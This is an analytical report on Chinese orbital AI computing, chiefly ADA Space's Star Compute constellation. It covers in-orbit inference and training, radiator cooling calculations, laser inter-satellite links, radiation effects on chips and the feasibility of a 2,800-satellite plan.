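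Chinese reports often call the constellation the world's first with a "whole orbit interconnected" (整轨互联). Six linked satellites are too few to connect a whole orbit. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, the Earth blocks the line of sight between satellites more than about 40 degrees apart, so a closed ring needs at least nine. Twelve evenly spaced satellites could form one, but the lab has not reported doing this, so the phrase makes sense only as a description of the design.

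Six linked satellites was most likely still the record sixteen months after the launch. Li gave that number in late May 2026, and Guangming Daily's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？* (2026) repeated on 25 September that six satellites were linked and three could share a task. Newspapers may have been copying an old fact sheet, but somebody was updating the lists, since the number of models in them rose from 11 to 20 in that time.

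### Qwen3 in under two minutes

ADA Space uploaded Alibaba's language model Qwen3 to Group 01 in November 2025. Wang Yabo, an executive vice-president of ADA Space, announced this on 26 January 2026 at a CAICT seminar, which is why the World Internet Conference (2026) dates the upload to January. ADA Space sent questions up by radio, the model answered them on board, and the satellites sent the answers back. This took less than two minutes, according to Science and Technology Daily's *全球首次!通用大模型太空在轨部署成功* (2026).

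A radio signal takes only a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite at that altitude, so nearly all of the two minutes must have been spent running the model or handling the messages at either end. ADA Space did not say how long the answers were, so we can't calculate the model's speed. It also did not say which version of Qwen3 it used. Alibaba publishes versions with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. The two minutes presumably exclude any wait for a satellite to come into view, which could be much longer for an ordinary user.

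Wang Yabo called the upload a world first, in carefully limited terms. The claim in China Daily (2026) is that nobody had previously sent a general-purpose large model from the ground to "an operational satellite constellation in orbit". Several earlier or simultaneous cases come close:

- The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced in August 2024 that it had run a language model on a computer aboard the International Space Station.
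- A Chinese Academy of Sciences model called JigonGPT had been in orbit for more than 100 days by 10 May 2025, according to the Institute of Computing Technology's *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (2025).
- Starcloud-1 ran Google's Gemma model, but Science and Technology Daily reports that the satellite carried its model up with it.

None of them clearly meets every condition in the claim, so it may well be true. The claim is narrow, though, because language models had already run in space, one on a space station rather than a constellation and another loaded before launch rather than uploaded afterward. ADA Space added the ability to change the model after launch, which is useful because a satellite may last for years and language models become outdated in months.

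Zhejiang Lab's claim to have the largest remote-sensing model in orbit faces similar competition. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), published a month after the survey of stadiums and bridges, claims the first demonstration in orbit of a type of large model trained on images of the Earth, which could be true even if Zhejiang Lab's model is the largest.

### Nineteen tests and a robot

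By March 2026, ADA Space had tested robot control with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the World Internet Conference, OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI models operate other software, sent a spoken command to the satellites and turned the reply from the model in orbit into movements of a humanoid robot. ADA Space announced on 3 April that the system had passed CAICT's tests.

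CAICT ran 19 tests and the system passed them all, 凤凰网 reports. The tests covered the whole process, from the first command to the robot's report on what it had done. This is better evidence than a demonstration video, because an outside institute examined each step. But the published account does not include the standard for passing, the number of attempts or the energy the satellite used.

It also leaves out the delay between the command and the movement, which is probably the most important number for a robot. If the delay was close to the two minutes of the Qwen3 trial, the model in orbit could only have chosen a general action, such as walking to a door, and the robot's own computer would have had to keep it from falling or hitting furniture.

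The World Internet Conference suggests using such a system for robots, self-driving vehicles and drones when ground networks are unreliable. Group 01 could not offer that as a regular service because its twelve satellites share a single orbital plane, and a given place on Earth passes under that plane only about twice a day. Unless the company launched satellites into many more planes, a drone that lost its network might wait most of the day for instructions.

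## How the satellites are to be cooled

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A data center on Earth gets rid of that heat with fans and water, while a satellite has to radiate it away as infrared light. ADA Space's October satellites carry a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling loop and large radiators that unfold in orbit. Some critics think heat rules out orbital data centers, while others think it only makes them heavier and more expensive.

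### Why a cold place is bad at cooling

A laptop on Earth loses heat mainly to the air around it, which warms up and moves away. A computer in orbit has no air around it, and the vacuum is a near-perfect insulator, as SatNews' *The "Physics Wall"* (2026) points out. A thermos flask keeps coffee hot in the same way, with a vacuum between its walls. 新京报's *算力上天、火箭成列、卫星出海* (2026) describes space as a natural "cold store" with a background temperature near −269 °C. That figure is about right, but the background temperature has little to do with how fast a computer cools.

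Every object gives off infrared light and absorbs some from its surroundings. The cold of deep space helps cool a panel because the panel absorbs almost no infrared light from it. But the rate at which the panel gives off heat depends on its own temperature, and that rate is low at room temperature.

### From the chip to the panel

Nvidia's H100 chip can draw 700 watts and has an area of about 8 square centimeters, so it gives off nearly a million watts per square meter. A radiator at room temperature radiates less than a thousand, so the cooling system has to spread the heat over roughly a thousand times the area of the chips.

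ADA Space has not published the design of its loop, but systems of this type generally work as follows:

1. Heat passes from the chip into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside.
2. A pump pushes liquid through the channels, and the liquid warms up. If the liquid is water and warms by 10 degrees, about 14 liters a minute can carry away 10 kilowatts.
3. The liquid flows to the radiator through a flexible or rotating joint, since the radiator has to fold against the satellite for launch.
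4. Tubes carry the liquid through the radiator panel, where fins or thin graphite sheets spread the heat across the surface.
5. The surface radiates the heat into space, and the cooled liquid returns to the pump.

Heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so the temperature drops at each step from the chip to the panel. If a chip has to stay below 85 °C and the temperature drops by a total of 30 degrees along the way, the panel has to stay below 55 °C.

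In a liquid cooling system, pumps and joints can fail, and a small meteoroid can puncture a tube. Astronauts have had to make spacewalks to deal with ammonia leaking from the International Space Station's cooling system, but nobody could do that for these satellites. The liquid can also freeze when the computer is idle. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* describes a design that cools its chips with water and relies on the continuous sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit to keep the water from freezing.

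Google's Suncatcher prototype uses heat pipes, according to 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026). A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. It needs no pump, but it is usually less suitable than a pumped system for moving many kilowatts over several meters.

### How large the radiators have to be

Each square meter of a surface radiates a power of

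εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

At 300 K, or 27 °C, one face of a panel radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts per square meter. Both faces together radiate about 830 watts per square meter of panel, so radiating 10 kilowatts takes a panel of about 12 square meters.

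| Panel temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Panel area for 10 kilowatts | Panel area for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 12.1 m² | 1.21 million m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 W | 8.3 m² | 0.83 million m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,910 W | 5.2 m² | 0.52 million m² |

The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so running it 10 percent hotter, from 350 to 385 K in Turyshev's example, reduces the area needed by almost a third. But 385 K is 112 °C, and the chips would have to be even hotter, which most AI chips can't tolerate.

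These areas leave out the heat the panel absorbs. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter on average. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, a panel edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun would absorb about 110 watts per square meter, and the area needed to radiate 10 kilowatts at 300 K would grow from 12 square meters to 14. If one face pointed straight at the Sun, even a panel with a white coating that absorbed only a fifth of the light would take in another 270 watts per square meter, and it would need an area of more than 22 square meters. A dawn-dusk orbit makes this easier to avoid because the Sun stays on roughly the same side of the satellite.

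Cooling one gigawatt of computing, the scale of the largest plans, would take about 1.2 million square meters of radiators at 300 K, equal to a square 1.1 kilometers on a side. The solar panels would cover nearly five times that area, 5.6 million square meters, at Turyshev's figure of 5,640 square meters per megawatt. They need more area because a square meter of panel supplies only about 180 watts of computing in his calculation, while a square meter of radiator can shed 830 watts of heat.

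### The space station and lighter designs

The International Space Station can shed about 126 kilowatts of heat, using 645 square meters of radiators that weigh nearly 10 tons. That works out to about 195 watts per square meter, less than a quarter of the ideal figure for a radiator at 300 K. One reason is that colder radiators shed less heat, and the station's main cooling loops run close to freezing, partly because people live on board.

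At the station's ratios, shedding 10 kilowatts of heat would require 51 square meters of radiators weighing almost 800 kilograms. The spacecraft on the October rocket averaged less than 400 kilograms each, so ADA Space must have built radiators that are much lighter per kilowatt, unless one satellite took up much of the rocket's capacity.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that carbon-fiber radiator panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the space station's radiators. A 10-kilowatt radiator system would then weigh 28 to 59 kilograms. Nobody has deployed radiators this light at the scale of an orbital data center. The tether design assumes an even lighter radiator, with 5 kilograms and 6 square meters shedding about 2 kilowatts, or 400 watts per kilogram, but that weight excludes the pump and the rest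 of the cooling loop. Its figure for heat shed per unit of area is more conservative, at about 330 watts per square meter with the electronics at 80 °C.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes placing the chips behind the solar cells, on a sheet that serves as both the panel's frame and its radiator. A solar panel in orbit already has to radiate away all the sunlight it absorbs. If its electricity powers a chip on the same panel, that energy also becomes heat there, so the total does not change. The panel would settle at roughly 60 °C, which chips can tolerate, and the design would need no pumps or joints to move the heat. The disadvantage is that the chips are scattered over thousands of panels, which suits many small inference jobs better than training.

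### Does heat rule out orbital data centers?

SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its planned computing satellites would stay cool by radiating their heat. SpaceWar's *The Shadow Side* (2026) argues that this works for a solar power array but is "physically inadequate for a GPU cluster." That is wrong about radiators, which shed a watt of heat from an AI chip as easily as a watt from a radio transmitter.

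SpaceX's internet satellites are good evidence that a satellite can shed tens of kilowatts of heat. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates that a Starlink V2 mini with 40 kilowatts of power would need a two-sided panel of 19 square meters at 370 K. Pictures of the satellite suggest its radiators are a third to half that size. The paper's possible explanations include solar cells less efficient than it assumed and batteries that store part of the power. NSDPI puts the satellite's power at 27 kilowatts, which would cut the panel to about 13 square meters and explain much of the gap.

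The paper concludes that cooling without pumps could plausibly extend to 100 kilowatts, which by its formula needs 47 square meters of radiator. That area is optimistic, because the formula leaves out absorbed heat, emissivity and the temperature drop between chip and radiator. It uses a radiator temperature of 370 K, which comes from an Elon Musk post about the temperature at which chips are designed to operate, but the radiator would have to be cooler than the chips. Even a radiator three times as large, though, would be much smaller than the roughly 560 square meters of solar panels that Turyshev's ratio gives for 100 kilowatts.

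SpaceWar's objection makes more sense if it is about how concentrated the heat is. A Starlink satellite can spread its electronics out, while an AI server produces several kilowatts of heat in a small box. In simulations for *Space-CIM* (2026), a graphics chip and the memory stacks beside it developed severe hotspots when the radiator was small, and the chip had to slow down. *Space-CIM* argues for a rival type of chip that computes inside its memory, so the simulations may not have included every way to improve the graphics chip's cooling.

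*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls heat a "hidden bottleneck" for a different reason. A radiator of the right size can still shed too little heat if a solar panel or antenna blocks its view of space, or if it points the wrong way for part of the orbit. The paper suggests that software forecast how much heat the satellite will be able to shed, and then slow the chips, switch to a simpler model or postpone a job when necessary. A satellite that often has to do this does less computing than its chips' rated speed would allow.

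The remaining disagreement is about weight and money. NSDPI writes that the vacuum removes the cooling constraint on training large models, but a few pages later it cites a conflicting estimate that getting rid of heat would make up over 33 percent of an orbital data center's operating costs. For one gigawatt, radiators like the space station's would weigh about 77,000 tons, while Forethought's would weigh between 2,800 and 5,900. NSDPI's cost model assumes satellites that generate 37 watts per kilogram of their total weight, or about 27,000 tons for a gigawatt. Forethought's radiators would make up a tenth to a fifth of that weight, a serious expense but hardly a decisive one. Radiators like the space station's would weigh nearly three times as much as the model assumes for the entire satellites.

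Heat doesn't rule out orbital data centers, but their cost depends heavily on lightweight radiators that nobody has yet used on a large scale, so even a 10-kilowatt test in orbit is worth doing.

### What would show that ADA Space's system works

新京报's *6颗算力卫星发射升空* (2026) reports that a supplier built the solar panels for six of the October satellites, each slightly over 4 square meters. The company says its first-generation panels are 19.5 percent efficient, so each satellite would generate about 1 kilowatt in full sunlight. A radiator at 300 K needs only 1.2 square meters to shed that much heat, and the satellite's own walls might be enough. The 10-kilowatt loop is therefore presumably on Libra, which also has a much larger computer.

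ADA Space compares Libra's 45-minute training run with Google's prototype, which can run for about 15 minutes at a time. Deng and Li (2026), in *Proyecto chino "Cómputo Estelar" completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA*, and 快科技 both attribute Google's limit to heat. The comparison is weak because Google built its refrigerator-sized satellite to test whether its chips survive launch, radiation and large temperature swings, so it had little need for radiators that could cool them continuously.

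Libra's 45-minute run is also too short to show that the radiators can keep up, unless the computer runs at full power. A satellite can store heat for a while by warming up. If Libra weighs 400 kilograms and takes as much energy to warm as the same weight of aluminum, then 3 kilowatts for 45 minutes would warm it by only 23 degrees even if its radiators shed no heat, so a run at that power would be weak evidence that they work. The full 10 kilowatts would warm it by 76 degrees, probably enough to shut down the computer, so completing the run at that power would be strong evidence.

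Chenguang-1, the Chinese test satellite launched in July, carries a liquid-cooled server and a flexible graphene radiator, which together handled a peak of 6 kilowatts of heat, according to 新京报. The newspaper does not report how long the peak lasted.

To show that Libra's system works, ADA Space could publish the power its computer draws, the area of its radiators, and the temperature of the liquid as it enters and leaves them. Multiplying the flow rate by the temperature drop and the liquid's heat capacity gives the heat the radiators remove. At a steady 10 kilowatts, the temperatures should stop rising and stay about the same for several orbits, without the chips slowing down. The company should repeat the test after a year, because sunlight gradually darkens radiator coatings and makes them absorb more heat.

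## Training a model in orbit and linking satellites by laser

Libra's 45-minute run tested training as well as cooling. Deng says training in orbit goes a step further than putting finished models on satellites. One satellite is far too slow to train a large model from scratch, but several could share the work if fast lasers linked them. ADA Space also plans to test such links, but its November results cover only the training.

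### What Libra did

ADA Space says it is training a "foundation model", which normally means a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. Companies usually build one from nothing by training it on trillions of words for weeks or months. Libra did something much smaller, running the steps of training on a model for less than an hour. 智通财经 reports that it completed the whole cycle in orbit, which works as follows:

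1. In the forward pass, the computer runs some text through the model and gets a probability for each possible next word. The loss is a number that measures how far these predictions were from the real text.
2. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model's layers and calculates a gradient for every parameter. The gradient is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
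3. The computer moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle with new text.

Inference needs only the forward pass, and Group 01 did only inference when it answered questions with Qwen3 in November 2025. Engineers can also update a model in orbit without training it there, by sending up new parameters from the ground. Sending up an 8-bit version of Qwen3-32B would take 43 minutes at 100 megabits per second, or about seven passes over a ground station.

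Earlier tests in orbit were mostly limited to inference and light fine-tuning, according to Jiemian. Light fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, often extra ones added for the purpose. Full-parameter training changes all of the model's parameters and needs much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and running averages that set the size of the next change. For Qwen3-32B, that comes to about 512 gigabytes. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which has about the same rated speed as Libra, has 640 gigabytes of memory across its eight chips. If Libra has a similar amount, full-parameter training of Qwen3-32B would be possible but would leave little memory to spare.

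It is unclear whether Libra did this, because ADA Space has not named the model in the 45-minute run. In a release on ACN Newswire, ADA Space calls Qwen3-32B one of the largest models trained in orbit, but Alibaba had already trained it on the ground, so Libra can only have trained it further, perhaps with just light fine-tuning.

ADA Space has not disclosed what data it used, how much it used, or the loss at the start and end of the run. A falling loss shows that the training procedure worked, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at anything, because training loss also falls when a model memorizes a small dataset. The usual check is to measure the loss on text the model has not seen, before and after training.

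The "world record" in the release is for the longest continuous training run within a single orbit. ADA Space does not claim the first training in orbit, which would be hard to defend because the American company Starcloud trained a small language model on its satellite in 2025. Google's prototype is an odd comparison for a training record because it runs Gemma, an already trained model, according to 快科技. Google had announced only a response from the prototype, in the last week of October (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

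A satellite can train a model in shorter runs, because its computer can save its progress, stop to cool down and continue later. But in a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite with enough power and cooling should be able to train for days without stopping. ADA Space has not explained why Libra's run ended after about half an orbit.

### How long a training run would take

A rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed to train a language model:

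operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

For example, a small model with 1 billion parameters might train on 20 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At 30 percent of its 2 PFLOPS peak, one of Dongfang Tiansuan's payloads would do 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and finish in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

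The table uses the same method for larger training runs. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to cover models at 10²⁶ operations.

| Training run | Operations | One 2 PFLOPS payload | All six payloads | Libra (32 PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days | 9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 148 days | 25 days | 9 days |
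| 32 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 365 years | 61 years | 23 years |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 5,300 years | 880 years | 330 years |

The column for six payloads assumes they lose no time exchanging data, so its times are too short. All the times also depend on numerical precision. Much training still uses 16-bit numbers, which would roughly double Libra's times. If Dongfang Tiansuan's figure of 2 PFLOPS is for 4-bit numbers, its payloads could take four times as long as the table shows. 上海科技 describes the payloads as built for inference, so they may need new software to train a model at all.

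By the same method, Libra could have put about 137 million tokens through Qwen3-32B in 45 minutes and 33 seconds, or one 260,000th of the text that Alibaba used to train the model. That is enough to adapt a model to a narrow task, such as writing reports in a particular format.

The small run in the first row is realistic in orbit but would also be very cheap on the ground. An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed close to that of one payload and rents for roughly two or three dollars an hour, so the run would cost perhaps $150. Training in orbit makes more sense if the data is already there. For instance, a satellite could adjust its fire detector using its own new images without sending them all to the ground, though someone would still have to identify which images showed a fire.

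### Why satellites that train together need fast links

The simplest way to train one model on several satellites is to give each a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the satellites average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. No satellite can start the next step until this exchange is finished.

A model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion gradients, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. One satellite can send them to another by laser in 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, or in 0.3 seconds at 400. Sending them by radio at 100 megabits per second would take 21 minutes. Averaging the gradients across six satellites takes somewhat longer than a single transfer, because the data has to reach all of them.

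How much a 1.3-second delay slows training depends on how fast the satellites compute. If each step uses a million tokens, six of Dongfang Tiansuan's payloads would need about 13 seconds to compute it, so a 100-gigabit link would add about a tenth to that time. Six satellites like Libra would compute the same step in 0.8 seconds, less time than they would spend waiting for the link. Faster computers need faster links, but the satellites in orbit now are slow enough that a 100-gigabit laser would serve them fairly well.

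A larger model may not fit on one satellite. The satellites would then have to divide the model itself, for example by layers, and pass intermediate results to each other many times within each training step. On the ground, each chip in a DGX H100 can exchange data with the others at up to 7.2 terabits per second, eighteen times the speed of a 400-gigabit laser. This difference is a good reason to put so much computing power on a single satellite, as ADA Space did.

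Google would instead fly its satellites very close together. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver ten times closer collects up to a hundred times as much light, and stronger light can carry more data. In a test on the ground, Google sent 1.6 terabits per second between a pair of optical transceivers, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. That paper's own design keeps everything on one spacecraft, so it can reach 800 gigabits per second with copper wires half a meter long.

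Fast links are easier to use for sending data from the satellites that collect it to computing satellites than for training a model. Xie Lina of CAICT, quoted by Deng and Li, suggests connecting the two kinds of satellite by laser and says this could cut the time for a disaster alert from hours to seconds. The large imaging satellite that collects 100,000 gigabytes a day could send a day's data to a computing satellite in 2.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second, or in 33 minutes at 400. An alert within seconds is possible only if the laser link is already running when the picture is taken and a ground station or relay satellite is in reach to receive the result.

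### Aiming a laser at a moving satellite

A radio antenna can cover a wide area, but a laser terminal has to hit one other spacecraft. A typical beam might spread by about 20 microradians, or 2 centimeters per kilometer. After 2,000 kilometers it is only 40 meters wide. Two satellites usually set up a link in three stages:

1. **Pointing.** Each satellite calculates from the two orbits where its partner will be and turns its terminal that way. It has to aim slightly ahead, because the partner moves about 50 meters while the light travels 2,000 kilometers.
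2. **Acquisition.** A satellite may know its own orientation only to a hundredth of a degree, which is almost nine times the width of the beam. One satellite therefore sweeps its beam in a spiral over the area where the partner should be. When a sensor on the partner detects the light, the partner sends a beam back along the same line, and both then narrow their aim.
3. **Tracking.** A small, fast mirror keeps correcting the beam's direction, often hundreds of times a second or more, because motors and wheels make the satellite vibrate. A pump in a liquid cooling loop adds to the vibration.

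How long a link lasts depends mostly on the orbits. Satellites that follow each other around the same orbit stay nearly the same distance apart, so each can stay linked to the ones ahead and behind for a long time. Satellites at different heights drift apart. An orbit at 500 kilometers takes about two minutes less than one at 600, so the lower satellite overtakes the higher one roughly every three days.

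Two satellites in orbits tilted relative to each other may come close only near the points where their orbits cross, before the Earth blocks the line between them again. Each must then repeat the acquisition with another satellite, which can take seconds to minutes. The network also needs software that predicts which links will be open and plans a route for the data.

This could be a problem for ADA Space's plan to have the eight new satellites work with the twelve in Group 01. Six of those twelve had working links by February 2026. The new satellites are in a dawn-dusk orbit, while reports on the first launch mention only a sun-synchronous orbit. If the two groups cross the equator at different times of day, their orbits are at an angle to each other, and links between them would probably be intermittent. Intermittent links would be good enough for passing on a finished result but would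 make training harder.

### The speeds reached so far

Lanta reported the fastest laser link of any company on the October rocket, reaching 400 gigabits per second with its first two satellites. According to 第一财经, the satellites also held stable links for long periods and tested a flexible solar panel that unrolls in orbit. Lanta and China Mobile's research institute used the pair to send data between satellites by laser and then to the ground by microwave, which Lanta calls a first in China. The combination is useful because microwaves get through clouds.

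第一财经 does not report how far apart the satellites were when they transmitted at 400 gigabits per second, or how long they kept up that speed. With the same equipment, a link over 100 kilometers receives up to 400 times as much light as one over 2,000 kilometers, so the record may be of little use to a constellation whose satellites are far apart.

Lanta's two new satellites carry laser terminals with larger apertures. Doubling the diameter of the telescopes at both ends can put sixteen times as much light on the detector, because the beam spreads half as much and the receiver has four times the area. The narrower beam is harder to aim. A router built into the laser module lets each satellite relay data meant for others, which a large network needs because most pairs of satellites will have no direct link.

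Links to the ground are slower. AIRSAT-02, the Chinese Academy of Sciences satellite that reached 120 gigabits per second, started at 60. Its operators doubled the speed in January 2026 by changing the satellite's software in orbit, according to 反熵. The longest continuous transmission lasted 108 seconds and averaged 117 gigabits per second. But a satellite that gets only one such session a day sends less data in that session than a 100-megabit-per-second radio link would send running continuously for a day and a half.

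Laser links to the ground are harder because turbulence in the air bends and blurs the beam, and the satellite crosses the sky in minutes. On 20 September 2026, Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen launched a 150-kilogram satellite that carries a computer, mobile-network equipment and a laser terminal. The laboratory plans to test a 100-gigabit link to the ground. 反熵 points out that a data center on Earth can add switches and fiber when its network becomes too slow, while a constellation often needs new satellites.

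ADA Space has not published the speed of its own lasers or said how many of the eight satellites have to be connected for the test to succeed. It calls the planned network "all-domain", 凤凰网 reports.

### Exchanging results less often

Satellites could also avoid the need for fast, permanent links by using DiLoCo, a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each computer trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging anything. The computers then average the changes their copies have made since the common starting point, and start again from the result. In the researchers' tests with eight copies, the model performed about as well as one trained with an exchange at every step, although the computers communicated 500 times less.

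Six of Dongfang Tiansuan's payloads would need almost two hours, longer than one orbit, to run 500 training steps on the 8-billion-parameter model. Sending the 16 gigabytes of changes to the model at the end would take about two minutes even at 1 gigabit per second. The satellites could wait until a partner came into view, and occasional link failures would do little harm. They could also round the changes to 8 or 4 bits before sending them, cutting the data by half or three quarters.

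This has worked on the ground over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents. Nobody seems to have done it across satellites.

With this method, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the final model can get worse if there are many copies or the exchanges are very rare. Every satellite also has to hold the whole model and everything needed to train it, about 128 gigabytes in this example. The method reduces communication but not computation, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations on the six payloads would still take 880 years.

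### Radiation

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes two ways radiation harms chips in orbit. As the dose accumulates over months and years, charge builds up in the chips' insulating layers, so transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. A single particle can also affect a chip immediately, usually by flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. More rarely, it causes a short circuit that destroys the chip unless the satellite cuts the power quickly.

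A flipped bit may be harmless or very harmful, depending on its position. In a 16-bit format common in AI, flipping the lowest bit of 0.01 changes it by less than 1 percent, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 3 × 10³⁶. An error like that spoils one answer during inference, but during training it can spread through the gradients to every parameter and, after the next exchange, to every satellite.

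The traditional protection is to use radiation-hardened chips, which are designed to withstand particles. SpaceX uses some in its Starlink satellites. But these chips are expensive, slower than ordinary ones and several generations behind them, and according to the paper they are not an option for affordable AI computing in orbit. The alternative is to shield ordinary chips and correct the errors.

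Google tested the radiation tolerance of its Trillium AI chip, a type of TPU, by putting it in a beam of 67 MeV protons. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years (a rad is a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). Google reported that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. It also reported that the dose caused no permanent failures up to 15,000 rad, the most any one chip received.

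These results are encouraging for aging, at least for Google's chip, but Libra's unnamed processors may do better or worse. The shielding is also heavy. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a case around a computer the size of a DGX H100 would weigh about 50 kilograms, although the satellite's own structure would provide some of the protection. Shielding is less effective against bit flips because the most energetic particles pass through it.

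Error-correcting codes deal with most bit flips in memory. A common code stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets the computer correct one wrong bit and detect two. Flips inside the arithmetic circuits are harder to catch because they can produce a wrong number that looks valid. The computer can repeat important calculations and compare the results, but this slows it down. In training, it can also skip any step with abnormally large gradients and return to a saved copy of the model if the loss jumps.

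The American company HPE has run ordinary commercial servers on the International Space Station, including for AI work. The station is an easier place for them than a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from radiation. Astronauts on the station can also replace parts that break.

Google's prototype, which launched on 1 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*), should provide better evidence. The answer it sent in late October shows that at least some of the hardware survived the launch. It provides little evidence about how the hardware ages, because a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would have received only about 12 rad of radiation by then.

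Libra's training run is even weaker evidence, because 45 minutes is too short to encounter many harmful particles. The twelve satellites of Group 01 have been in orbit for more than eighteen months, long enough to show how often their computers make errors or need restarting. ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab could help others in the field by publishing the error and restart counts.

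## ADA Space's plan for 2,800 satellites

ADA Space wants Star Compute to have 2,800 satellites by 2035, and the 20 now in orbit are less than 1 percent of that total. According to 每日经济新闻's *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功* (2026), 2,400 would run inference and 400 would train models. The company aims to have about 1,000 in commercial service before 2030, more than 95 percent of them for inference. By then it also wants to have tested a very large training satellite in orbit.

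Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) adds that the network would connect to more than 100 data centers on the ground. ADA Space has not explained what these would do. They could run jobs too big for the satellites, but a customer who can reach one of them may not need a satellite.

China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has approved building 60 of the 2,800 satellites. ADA Space says that even its first 100, due by 2028, depend on further approvals. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* describes the 2,800 satellites as "approved", but that is true only of the international registration of their orbits and radio frequencies, which covers more than 3,100 satellites.

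### Twenty-five satellites a month

Twenty satellites flew in the 17 months from May 2025 to October 2026, or 1.2 a month. To have 1,000 in orbit by the end of 2029, ADA Space would now have to launch about 25 a month.

ADA Space plans to build satellites much more slowly than that. According to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), it plans to produce 16 in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028. Even if all of them joined Star Compute, the constellation would have at most 132 satellites at the end of 2028 and would need almost 870 more in 2029.

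| Period | Satellites | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to October 2026 (launched) | 20 | 1.2 |
| 2027 (planned production) | 36 | 3 |
| 2028 (planned production) | 60 | 5 |
| 2029 (needed to reach 1,000) | about 870 | 72 |
| 2030 to 2035 (needed to reach 2,800) | 1,800 | 25 |

These figures don't include replacements. ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years, so the twelve in Group 01 should wear out between 2028 and 2030. To maintain the complete constellation, ADA Space would have to launch 47 satellites a month if each lasts five years, or 78 if each lasts three.

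SpaceX has shown that such rates are possible by launching its first 1,000 or so Starlink satellites in about 20 months, from May 2019 to January 2021. But it built them on its own production line and launched them on its own reusable rockets, while ADA Space has to buy launches.

### From 42 P to 2,500 P

The company aims for 100,000 P of computing power for inference and 1,000,000 P for training. That works out to about 42 P for each of the 2,400 inference satellites and 2,500 P for each of the 400 training satellites.

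The inference target of 42 P is close to the nominal 32 P of Libra, which ADA Space has already launched. Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, at 72 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and the server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. At that efficiency, 42 P would take 8.3 kilowatts, which is within the 10 kilowatts that Libra's cooling system is supposed to handle.

A training satellite would need 35 of these servers and about 500 kilowatts of power, fifty times as much as the system now under test. The International Space Station's main solar arrays generate at most about 120 kilowatts. By Turyshev's ratio, the satellite would need about 2,800 square meters of solar panels, in addition to its radiators. It would weigh more than 13 tons at the 37 watts per kilogram that NSDPI assumes. ADA Space says its current facilities are for satellites under 500 kilograms.

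ADA Space does not say which numerical precision it used for its targets. A training satellite would need about 250 kilowatts if the targets are for 4-bit numbers, or about a megawatt if they are for 16-bit numbers.

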